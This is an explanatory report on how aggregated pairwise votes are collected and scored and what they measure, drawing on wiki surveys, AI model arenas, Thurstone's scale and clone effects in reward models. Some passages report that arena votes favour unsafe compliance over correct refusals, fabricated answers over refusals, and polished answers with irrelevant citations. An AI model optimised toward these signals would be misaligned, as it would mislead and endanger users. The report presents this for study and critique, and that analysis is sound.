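# What aggregated pairwise preference votes measure about collective values

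## Pairwise votes and what is claimed for them

A pairwise vote is one person's choice between two options shown side by side. The options can be anything people can compare, such as two policy ideas, two moral principles or two answers from an AI model. An organiser learns very little from one vote, but a computer can combine thousands of votes into a ranking of all the options, even if each person saw only a few pairs. Cities and international organisations have used these rankings to learn what people want done, and AI companies use them to learn which models people prefer.

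Whether the options at the top of such a ranking show what a community values depends on many choices by the organisers, starting with the wording voters see on the screen.

### Voting in a wiki survey

All Our Ideas is a free website for wiki surveys, in which respondents vote on pairs of options and can add options for later respondents. It grew out of talks at Princeton University between the sociologist Matthew Salganik and Josh Weinstein, then president of the undergraduate student government, about how to collect and rank students' ideas. All Our Ideas' *About this project* dates their first survey to November 2008 and the public site to February 2010. The Citizens Foundation now maintains the software, and its *All Our Ideas* reports 30,957 surveys and 69,165,403 votes since 2010, an average of about 2,200 votes per survey.

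New York City's Mayor's Office used the site in 2010 to gather residents' ideas for its sustainability plan, and *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) uses that survey to show what a voter sees. The screen had a question at the top, which of two proposals was "a better idea for creating a greener, greater New York City", and two boxes below it. One box might read "Open schoolyards across the city as public playgrounds" and the other "Increase targeted tree plantings in neighborhoods with high asthma rates". The voter clicked one, and another pair appeared at once.

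Voters could click "I can't decide" if they could not choose between two proposals, or type in a new one if they thought both missed the point. If the Mayor's Office approved the new proposal, it joined the pool with the seed options, which the office had written before voting began, and was shown to later voters in pairs. Voters could stop at any time, and some voted only once or twice while a few voted hundreds of times. Anyone could see the scores, but only on a separate page, so that voters would not see how popular an idea was while they were choosing.

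### Voting in an arena

An arena is a site where users compare two anonymous AI answers to their own prompt and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking of models. The best-known arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, until the company shortened the name to Arena in January 2026, though some researchers still use the older name. This report capitalizes "Arena" only when it refers to that company.

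Arena calls a single comparison a battle, and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* sets out the steps. The user types a prompt on any subject and sees answers from two models whose names the site hides. The user can ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting for the answer they prefer. An earlier introduction from LMArena says a user can also call a tie or reject both answers. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws two new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking counts only votes on hidden models, so it excludes votes from another mode in which users pick the two models themselves.

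Arena (2026) reported that on 22 November 2026 its text chat ranking was based on 9,241,799 votes over 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. When it changed its name, Arena reported more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month. The text ranking has collected fewer votes since 2023 than the site has conversations in a month, so most conversations on the site never produce a vote in that ranking.

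The votes also have commercial value. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* annualised revenue of $100 million from a service that sells AI developers and other firms detailed analyses drawn from the site's users. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion by October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

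The two tools collect votes about different things, though they feel much alike to the voter. Everyone in the New York survey answered the same question, and the survey ranked the statements that voters read. In an arena, each user writes a question and reads one answer from each of two models, and the site counts the vote for or against the models. A vote that one explanation of a tax form is clearer than another becomes a small piece of evidence about the two models in general. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena turns votes into a ranking. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each AI model one score and assumes the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores, whoever is voting.

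### Thurstone's scale of offences

The method is much older than either website. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone of the University of Chicago tried to apply techniques for measuring sensation to moral opinion. His paper *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* describes how he paired each of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He told 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each pair. Students who found two offences equally serious still had to underline one, even if they were guessing.

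Thurstone's main idea was that the size of a majority indicates how far apart two items are on a scale. Suppose 90 per cent of students think murder is worse than smuggling, and 55 per cent think smuggling is worse than bootlegging. Then murder should be far above smuggling on a scale of seriousness, and smuggling only slightly above bootlegging.

To turn this into numbers he assumed that each offence has an average seriousness for the group, and that single judgments scatter around the average in a bell curve. The share of students who call one offence worse than another then depends on the gap between the two averages divided by the combined scatter. Seduction, at the time an offence, came out at 2.273 on the scale with a scatter of 0.438, and forgery at 1.562 with a scatter of 0.613. The calculation is

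(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) ≈ 0.94,

and a table of the bell curve converts 0.94 into 83 per cent. In the actual votes 82 per cent of the students had called seduction worse. Most of the other pairs Thurstone checked fitted about as well, though a few were off by 8 or 9 points. He had built the scale from the same votes, so the good fit shows that one line of numbers can summarise the students' answers. It does not show that the scale would predict anyone else's.

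In the paper, Thurstone first worked out the reasoning for one person who judges the same pair repeatedly, sometimes a little more harshly and sometimes less. His data, however, came from 266 students who judged each pair once. He called it "a weak point in the argument" that he had to treat disagreement between students as if it were one person's wavering around a common average.

The other passage concerns the top of the scale, where rape ranked above homicide even though 56 per cent of students called homicide more serious when they compared the two directly. This could happen because Thurstone computed each offence's position from its comparisons with all the others. He suggested that unreliable data might be the whole explanation, which is possible because, with 266 voters, a 56 to 44 split is only about two standard errors from an even one.

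He was careful to say that the scale measured seriousness "as judged" by these students, who might be quite wrong about the harm the offences do.

### Why organisers like pairs, and what they claim

Pairwise voting is appealing partly because it is quick. Citizens Foundation advertises a choice that takes seconds and works in any language, and Salganik and Levy add that people find voting on a series of pairs reasonably enjoyable. Because each vote is so small, an organiser can use as many or as few votes as a person is willing to give.

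New options are also easy to add, since they simply begin to appear in pairs. This matters because people tend to stay within the answers on offer. Salganik, in a later text also called *Wiki surveys*, recounts an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1979) on what people want most in a job. When respondents answered in their own words, nearly 60 per cent of the answers fell outside the five categories the researchers had written for the closed version of the question.

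Choosing between two options also forces people to set priorities. On a rating scale, a voter can give every good cause full marks, which is of little help to a city with a limited budget. But pairwise votes hold only relative information, as Salganik and Levy acknowledge. A voter who loves both proposals and a voter who detests both may make the same choice, so an option can rank first even if nobody much likes any of the options.

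Having the site choose each pair protects against manipulation when the pool of options is large, but the protection is fairly weak in a new pool with few options. Citizens Foundation calls the format "remarkably hard to manipulate", and the reason Salganik and Levy give is that voters can't choose which pair they see. Someone who wants to push one idea has to wait for it to come up. If the site draws pairs evenly, a given option appears in 2 of every *n* pairs, where *n* is the number of options. That is one pair in 125 with 250 options, but about one in twelve with 25, so a determined supporter will not have to wait long in the smaller pool.

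Claims about the results go further than these claims about the format. Citizens Foundation promises organisers a "transparent picture of group priorities". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran a wiki survey on education in 2010. In an interview with Salganik and Levy, the OECD's Joanne Caddy spoke of "those top priorities" and was struck by their wording, which she called "sort of constitutional language". Arena writes that its rankings are "grounded in community judgment" and that more voting makes them more "reliable and representative".

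Arena's two adjectives, reliable and representative, describe different properties. More votes make a ranking more reliable, meaning that repeating the exercise with similar voters would give nearly the same order. They do not by themselves make it representative, since even ten million votes could all come from one kind of user. Salganik and Levy were stricter about their own case studies, and drew conclusions only about the people who had responded.

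### Preference, judgment and value

Even if the right people vote, "priorities", "judgment" and "preference" are different things to measure. A preference is what I want, while a judgment is what I think is right, or best by some standard other than my own wishes. A value is a standard I would apply across many cases, including those where it leaves me worse off.

A New Yorker who cycles to work may want a protected bike lane on her own street, which is a preference. If asked what would be best for the city, she may say that better buses in the outer boroughs should come first, which is a judgment. She holds a value if her reason is that public money should go first to the people with the fewest alternatives, and if she would say the same about schools and clinics. The site would record the same vote whether she clicked on "better buses" for that reason or because she has a bad knee and is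 thinking of giving up cycling.

Existing tools use different kinds of questions. The Princeton students' 2008 survey was titled "Which do you want more?", which is a question about preference. New York's question about the "better idea" calls for a judgment, as does Thurstone's question about which offence is more serious. Arena's *How It Works* tells users to choose the answer that "best fits your needs", which is a practical preference. A user who asks for help with a job application may vote for the letter that inflates their experience and still believe that AI models should be honest.

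Voters don't state a value directly when they answer these questions, and a single vote probably can't reveal one. A person's values show in a pattern of decisions, when they apply the same standard to cases that otherwise have little in common. An organiser who wants to make claims about values can either look for such patterns in votes on concrete cases or add the standards themselves to the pool and let people vote on them.

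### Three principles and a hundred voters

A small invented example takes the second route. Suppose that 100 people vote on three principles for how an AI model should behave:

- A: "refuse any request that could hurt someone"
- B: "tell the truth"
- C: "explain things simply"

Fifty-five of these voters rank the principles A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes on all three pairs according to their own ranking. A beats B by 55 votes to 45, and beats C by the same margin. B beats C by 100 to 0, since both groups put truth above simplicity.

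To rank the options from these results, the organiser needs to give each one a score. Salganik and Levy prefer the average win rate, which is the percentage chance that a randomly drawn voter picks the option over another drawn at random from the pool. Scores run from 0 for an option that always loses to 100 for one that always wins. With three options, each option's score is the average of its two results, so B scores (45 + 100) / 2 = 72.5.

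| Option | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse harmful requests | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| B: tell the truth | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 |
| C: explain things simply | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 |

B leads by a wide margin, yet 55 of the 100 voters prefer A to B, and the same 55 prefer A to C. A is therefore the majority winner, meaning that more than half of voters prefer it to each of the other options. An organiser who published the average win rates would report that this public puts truth first, although most of its members put refusing harmful requests first. Thurstone's result for homicide and rape showed the same pattern, and he could attribute it to unreliable data. Unreliable data can't explain the result here, because every voter voted on every pair and nobody made a mistake.

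## Wording the question that voters answer

The 100 voters in the example ranked three principles for an AI model, but the example left out the question they were answering. Some of them might have put simple explanations first if asked which principle they wanted in the assistant they use at work, but refusing harmful requests first if asked which principle matters most in a model that strangers use.

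Salganik and Levy's statistical model gives every voter a number for every option, defined as how far the voter believes the option "answers the question being asked". A vague question will therefore produce scores that are hard to interpret, however many people vote.

### Better ideas and more important ones

New York asked voters to choose the "better idea", while the OECD asked, "Which is the more important action we need to take in education today?" A better idea has to work, so voters can reasonably count its cost or impracticality against it. Importance depends mostly on what is at stake, and people can call an aim important without knowing how to achieve it.

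The winning options differed in a similar way. New York's ten highest-scoring ideas included congestion pricing in lower Manhattan and plugging docked ships into the electricity grid. The OECD's ten included "Teach to think, not to regurgitate" and a commitment to education as a public good, which are closer to principles than to the "action" in its question. But the two surveys also had different subjects, voters and seed options, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. An organiser could test this by randomly splitting voters into two halves and asking each half a different question about the same pool of options.

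### What "better" means in arena votes

Arena users vote for the better answer to their own prompt, and each decides what "better" means. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts the possible reasons for preferring an answer into 21 categories. In a test on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, 50 raters chose "other reasons" only about 8 per cent of the time.

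In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to identify how two competing answers typically differ. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers estimated how an answer's chance of winning varies with that difference when length stays the same. In votes from LMArena, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a 19-point higher chance of winning, while answers that avoided sexual content had a 14-point lower chance. Answers that refused the user's request had a 31-point lower chance, the largest effect.

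The voter in an arena is the person who made the request, so the last figure doesn't show that the public thinks AI models should refuse less. When Movva and colleagues looked at the clearest cases, they found that correct refusals of toxic requests had lost to answers that were often unsafe. The preference was reversed in another dataset, HH-RLHF, where answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues also reversed LMArena votes in which an unsafe answer had beaten a refusal, then recomputed the ratings. The ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

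Voters may also be objecting to how a model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an explanation raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still more satisfied with answers the model had made up than with refusals. An arena vote against a refusal could come from any of these reactions, and the ranking counts it the same way in each case.

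Presentation has smaller effects on single votes, but they add up. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model to compare each feature's effect after allowing for the others and for which model wrote the answer. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11 per cent higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. More varied vocabulary went with 17 per cent higher odds, and greater length with 8 per cent.

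When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. The adjustment can remove real quality along with decoration, because a longer answer may be more complete and a well-organised one may be easier to use. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measures capability any better. The researchers recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings.

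These studies provide less evidence about correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might have dominated the votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide more relevant evidence from about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285), probably because few users open the links. All these figures are correlations, so some other quality of the answers could explain part of them.

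For the Community Alignment dataset, organisers asked people to hold conversations about values with a model. Answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although 75 per cent of the voters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what these people had asked. Someone who wants a quick dinner recipe can reject an answer that dwells on food miles and still care a great deal about the climate.

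Organisers can reduce some of this ambiguity by telling voters what to judge. *SocialArena* (2026) describes an arena for role-playing models in which voters had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer answer won 51 per cent of comparisons, close to chance. But the answers were short, with a median difference in length of only three tokens (words or parts of words), so the criteria may be only part of the reason length mattered so little.

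### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to write a question about values themselves. They were dissatisfied with votes on short statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", because people who support the same statement may mean different things by it. They define a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that is more than a means to an end. When someone is choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation expresses a value, while checking that it is open does not.

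In their method, a participant first picks a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do. The participant says what the chatbot should take into account, and GPT-4 then asks about choices the participant has made and what they attended to at the time. It uses the replies to write a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. One participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. The interview moved to the participant's own pregnancy scare in college and led to a card called "Religious Adherence", which the participant accepted "only with fellow Christians".

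Next, for each comparison, GPT-4 writes a story about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. Participants read the story with both cards and answer yes, no or not sure to whether the person became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with other concerns. If most participants answer yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.

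The arrows form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph. To find the leading values, they use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit for an arrow from a high-ranked value than for one from a low-ranked value. So if some participants think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, some of the support for B passes on to C.

The researchers tried the method with 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started. The researchers showed participants where their own value was in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

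These results are encouraging for a subject as divisive as abortion, but the stories make them hard to interpret. The researchers designed the prompts so that each move would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore hear a case for moving in one direction, rather than choosing between two cards with no argument for either. We would expect high agreement and few cycles if people share a sense of which values are wiser, but also if GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. Klingefjord and colleagues list this bias among their limitations. Researchers could test for it by showing other participants a story about the opposite move and counting how many also say yes.

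### What a relative choice leaves out

A question about which option is better gets a relative answer, however carefully an organiser words it, so any score computed from the answers is also relative. Arithmetic shows this for the average win rate. In any pair, the two options' chances of winning add up to 100 per cent. A pool of *n* options contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the chances add up to 50*n*(*n* − 1) over the whole pool. Each option's score is its total divided by *n* − 1, the number of rivals it has, so the scores add up to 50*n* and their average is always 50. In the example with three principles, the scores were 55, 72.5 and 22.5, which add up to 150.

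Suppose every voter in a town likes all 20 proposals for a park, and every voter in the next town detests the same 20. If both towns rank the proposals in the same order, their votes and scores will be identical. In both towns, a proposal with a score of 67 wins about two out of three contests against a randomly drawn rival. Reporting that score as "67 per cent support" would be wrong in both cases, because support is 100 per cent in the first town and zero in the second.

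To tell the towns apart, an organiser also has to ask for an absolute judgment. Arenas already collect a kind of absolute judgment, since users can vote that both answers are bad. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small arena that ran for four days in 2026, where 129 of the 1,291 counted votes were "both bad". Chatbot Arena has far more of these votes, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses its public records to study how people's standards change.

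The starting dataset contained about 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, of which 17.0 per cent were "both are bad" and another 18.7 per cent were ties. Ratings tend not to distinguish between these two kinds of vote. Chen and colleagues, for example, computed ratings by counting each as half a win for both models, so a pair of excellent answers and a pair of useless ones have the same effect.

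Chen and colleagues tested whether people judge the same model more harshly as time passes. They kept only votes on models that had not changed, either because the developer had published a fixed, dated version or because anyone could download the model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They compared each pair only with itself at different times, so that new models arriving could not affect the result.

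For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, although it had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.

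Harder questions explain little of the rise, because controlling for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced it only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. New, more demanding users can't fully explain it either, because the rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, though they identified voters by network address, which is imperfect. Newcomers were harsher too, from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against all their experience of AI, so standards rise as models in general improve. But they can't tell from their data whether voters demand more of an answer or have become better at noticing its faults.

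Across the site, the two trends nearly cancelled out. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4 per cent at the start to 20.6 per cent at the end.

Adding an absolute question, such as whether each proposal is acceptable, tells a city something that a ranking can't show. But if the city repeats the survey three years later, lower approval may only mean that residents' standards have risen. Chen and colleagues recommend that every comparison include a forced choice between the answers and a separate question about whether they are acceptable. They also recommend keeping some items unchanged from year to year so that organisers can measure how far standards have moved.

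### When people would rather not choose

A forced choice can also make people appear to have a preference they don't hold. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Moral Machine, a website where Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare if it could not spare everyone. Their 2018 paper reported that people tended to favour the young over the old, among other preferences. In a 2020 reply, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat the people equally, and most participants chose it.

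The reply may not settle the matter. A car with failed brakes will hit somebody, and a person who wants equal treatment still has to say what the car should do. They might want it to choose at random, or to ignore age and stay in its lane. Equal treatment is a requirement for how the car behaves across many crashes, so no single outcome can satisfy or violate it.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) develop this point into a general theory. They consider people who want a say in how an automated rule makes decisions, such as who receives a kidney. Organisers usually show them one case at a time and ask which outcome they prefer. This works if a person's view of each case doesn't depend on what the rule does in the others, but it does depend on that when the person cares about values such as proportionality, equality and equal treatment.

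A rule might have to allocate 100 kidneys, each time choosing between a patient from the north of a city and one from the south. If the northern patient always has a slightly better chance of recovery, a voter who sees one case at a time may choose the northern patient every time, for good medical reasons. A computer that learns from those votes will give all 100 kidneys to the north. The voter might be appalled, because they also believe that both halves of the city should get a reasonable share, but they had no way to express that belief when voting on one case at a time.

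More votes of the same kind would not help. Flanigan and Si show mathematically that some values of this type cannot be detected from choices about single cases, even by a researcher who suspects that voters hold them. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking voters about the rule as a whole, or by adding a statement such as "share kidneys fairly between neighbourhoods" to the pool.

They also worry about conflict between one person's values, which can arise even when every value applies neatly to the single case. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill either 1,000 people or the voter's mother. The voter may believe both that one should save as many people as possible and that one should protect one's family, and have no settled way to weigh the two. If forced to choose, the voter may click more or less at random, and differently the next time. Someone choosing whether the trolley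 should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag may also click at random, because they don't care. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as noise around two nearly equal scores, even though the first voter cares intensely.

Flanigan and Si would let people report that they are undecided, and ideally whether they are conflicted or indifferent. Their evidence comes from simulations in which a computer tries to learn the priorities of artificial voters. When these voters had to choose and settled their conflicts arbitrarily, the computer learned much less accurately by some measures and slightly less by others. When they could report indecision, it needed considerably fewer questions. This makes sense because a report of indecision shows that the considerations are close to balanced, which a vote for one side doesn't reveal.

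Real voters sometimes misuse such a button, which artificial voters have no reason to do. In one wiki survey, Salganik and Levy found a respondent clicking "I can't decide" until a favourite idea came up, and then voting for it. All Our Ideas now disregards any vote that immediately follows an "I can't decide", which also discards votes from people who were honestly unsure. Salganik and Levy's model leaves out the undecided answers themselves, which made up 3,178 of 31,893 responses in New York and 2,128 of 28,852 in the OECD's survey. Some of these people may have been torn between two things they cared about, while others may not have understood the proposals or may have liked neither, but the button recorded the same answer for all of them.

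## Choosing the options that compete

Voters in a wiki survey can propose options, but the organisers decide which proposals go to a vote. In an arena, AI companies supply the models. In both cases, people other than the voters decide which options compete, and this affects every option's score.

### From proposal to winner

New York's Mayor's Office opened its survey in October 2010 with 25 seed options drawn from earlier meetings and other outreach. Over about four months it received 464 more ideas. It approved 244 of them and rejected the rest as inappropriate or duplicates, so the pool grew to 269. The OECD's survey ran for one month that autumn and began with 60 seed options, six of which the organisers later withdrew. They approved 231 of 534 new ideas, for a final pool of 285.

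Most of the new ideas came from people voting on the site. After community meetings in New York, staff also uploaded ideas that residents had written on paper. At the OECD, 25 of the 60 seed options came from an internal trial before the public launch.

An idea added late has less time to collect votes. All Our Ideas compensates by showing pairs with fewer votes more often, so a pair with no votes is roughly ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine.

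Eight of the top ten ideas in New York and seven of the top ten at the OECD came from participants. Salganik and Levy explain this by the number of ideas in each batch, their average score, and how much their scores vary. In both surveys, participants' ideas scored lower on average than the seed options. But participants' ideas were much more numerous and their scores varied more, so they included most of the top ten as well as some of the least popular ideas.

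Suppose, for example, that 25 seed options average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that 244 participants' ideas average 49 with a standard deviation of 14. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the best of the 25 will typically be about 2 standard deviations above its group's average, and the best of the 244 about 2.8. The best seed option would score about 80 and the best participant's idea about 88.

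Participants' ideas took eight of the top ten places in New York and seven in the OECD's vote, slightly fewer than their share of the final pools (91 and 81 per cent). In New York, 2 of the 25 seed options reached the top ten, compared with 8 of the 244 participants' ideas. These results are a good reason for organisers to accept many proposals, but they don't show that a typical resident's idea is more popular than a typical official's.

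Salganik and Levy interviewed the organisers and found that the successful additions were of two kinds. Some ideas were new to the organisers, such as plugging docked ships into the electricity grid, which involved both energy and freight, areas that the Mayor's Office handled separately. Others expressed familiar aims in new wording. New York's top idea was "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed" (fracking is a way of drilling for oil and gas). An official said that the office would have written "protect the watershed" without mentioning fracking. Julie Harris of the OECD called "Teach to think, not to regurgitate" "very un-OECD-speak, which we liked".

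A vote therefore measures an option's aim and its wording together. New Yorkers may have been voting for clean water, against fracking, or for whichever sentence was more vivid than the other options. An organiser could learn more by including both versions, although near-identical options cause their own problems.

### What moderators removed from a survey on AI risk

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey in which the organisers wrote most of the options. The Project, an American nonprofit, ran the survey on All Our Ideas for two weeks in June 2023. It recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results, and also sent the survey to some ChatGPT users.

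Participants voted on ways to complete an unfinished sentence about making AI safe for the public, which ended with "I want to make sure…". The organisers hoped to learn which evaluations, or tests of AI models, the public would want. They wrote 92 seed options about which harms matter, who is affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks. One was "The language model does not pretend to be human". Participants added 44 more, for a total of 136.

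The score was based on each statement's wins and losses. These were the five highest and five lowest, in shortened form:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI models; relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact-checking, hate speech, violence and harmful questions | 64 |
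| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| AI is not used for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't become too attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 |
| The model repeats what its user will agree with (probably missing a "not") | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models should be as free to speak as people are | 33 |
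| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although they wrote only a third of the pool. The number of submissions therefore can't explain the result, whereas in New York it could. If authorship made no difference, the chance of participants taking all five places would be about 0.3 per cent.

A more likely explanation is that their statements were broader. The organisers wrote their own statements with particular tests in mind, whereas few voters have reason to reject the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them. Some winning statements also combine several concerns. People who voted for the top statement may have wanted the public to understand AI, wanted people not to rely on it too much, or both. OpenAI responded to the concern about overreliance, agreeing that it needed more thorough evaluation.

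The organisers had set their moderation rules beforehand. They removed duplicates, nonsense such as "Kkk", hateful or offensive statements, and irrelevant ones such as "Want to learn more about this". They also removed statements that they "could not action on", such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." They rewrote some statements with confusing grammar and returned them to the pool.

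The rule about action limits what the ranking can measure. People who think nobody should build AI could still vote, but only for the closest remaining statement, which might be one about strict regulation. Their votes would then count as support for regulated AI. The published scores are only relative, so they can't show how many voters were in this position.

The rule also treated two extreme views differently. The statement about letting AI run wild stayed in the pool and came last, so the Collective Intelligence Project could report that participants had rejected it. Participants could not vote on the view that AI should not exist. The low score for the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests this view might have done badly too, but that comparison doesn't fit grammatically after "I want to make sure", which may have lowered its score.

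There is still a strong case for moderation, because voters who see abuse or nonsense may leave, and each added option reduces the average number of votes per option. New York's final scores were based on 26,604 valid votes, fewer than the 36,046 possible pairs of its 269 options. Each option appeared in about 198 votes on average. If the Mayor's Office had approved every proposal, that average would have fallen to about 109 with the same number of votes.

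Removing a statement on the grounds that nobody can act on it is harder to defend, because whether anyone can act on it depends on who is listening. A team that designs tests for AI models can do little with a call to abandon AI, but a legislature or a company could act on it. Organisers who need a narrow pool can publish the statements they removed and their reasons. They can also put the excluded view to voters as a separate yes-or-no question, which would show how many people hold it without taking votes from the other options.

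### How a losing option changes the winner

Removing an unpopular option that was never going to win can change which of the others wins, as the example of 100 voters shows. Fifty-five of them put refusing harmful requests (A) ahead of truth (B) and simplicity (C), and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

If the organiser puts only A and B in the pool, A leads by 55 to 45. Adding C puts B ahead, with a score of 72.5 to A's 55, even though no voter has changed their mind and C is nobody's first choice. B gains because all 100 voters prefer it to C, while only 55 prefer A to C. If a moderator rejects C as too vague, A therefore finishes first instead of B.

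Now suppose a participant adds "use plain words", and everybody ranks it just below C. C's score more than doubles, from 22.5 to (45 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 48.3, because C always beats the new option. If the participant had instead added a slightly weaker version of A, A would have returned to first place.

| Option | Pool of A and B | Pool of A, B and C | With a near-copy of C | With a near-copy of A |
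|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse harmful requests | 55 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| B: tell the truth | 45 | 72.5 | 81.7 | 63.3 |
| C: explain things simply | – | 22.5 | 48.3 | 30 |
| The near-copy | – | – | 15 | 36.7 |

In all four pools, 55 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. Publishing the result for each pair alongside the scores would let readers see this.

Voting theorists call near-copies clones. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, in which a set of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. Tideman had encountered the problem himself when he won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend.

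His trick worked because similar candidates usually hurt each other when each person votes for only one. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat won with 116,677 votes. The official Republican candidate received 86,923, and a Republican who ran as an independent after losing the primary received 95,519. When options are ranked by average win rate instead, a near-copy can help the original, because the copy takes no votes from it in other pairs and may be easy for it to beat.

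One near-copy makes little difference to scores in a large pool. Two of New York's ten highest-scoring ideas were about connecting the city's bike lanes, even though moderators were rejecting duplicates. But each idea competed against 268 others, so adding or removing one of them would change a score by less than half a point. Only a group of similar ideas would change scores much, which could easily happen if many people propose the same popular thing in different words.

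### Giving similar options less weight

Removing duplicates by hand is impractical when the options are thousands of AI answers. Developers use votes on such answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train an AI model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that when a reward model is fitted in the standard way, adding a near-copy of an existing answer can substantially change the scores, however close the copy is.

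Their remedy is to give an answer less weight if others resemble it. They treat all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together. Each answer in the pool gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. In one example, the space is a square and an answer in one corner has a weight of 0.375. After a near-copy is added beside it, the two answers have weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone.

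A simple version for the 100 voters gives comparisons against C and its near-copy half weight each, and comparisons against A and B full weight. A and B then return to 55 and 72.5, their scores before the near-copy arrived. C falls from 48.3 to 38, still well above its earlier 22.5, mainly because everyone prefers C to its near-copy. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues assumes that people value almost identical answers almost equally, so votes between them would split nearly evenly.

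They also tried the remedy on answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of voter, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the standard method, descriptions that emphasised romance had the highest average score at first, but those that emphasised art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the new weights, the averages for all three topics hardly changed.

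No people voted in this trial, and Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice. There is reason to expect many near-copies, though. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model asked the same question many times tends to produce a few basic answers in many different wordings. How often each answer appears in the pool then depends largely on what the model tends to produce, and voters don't affect it.

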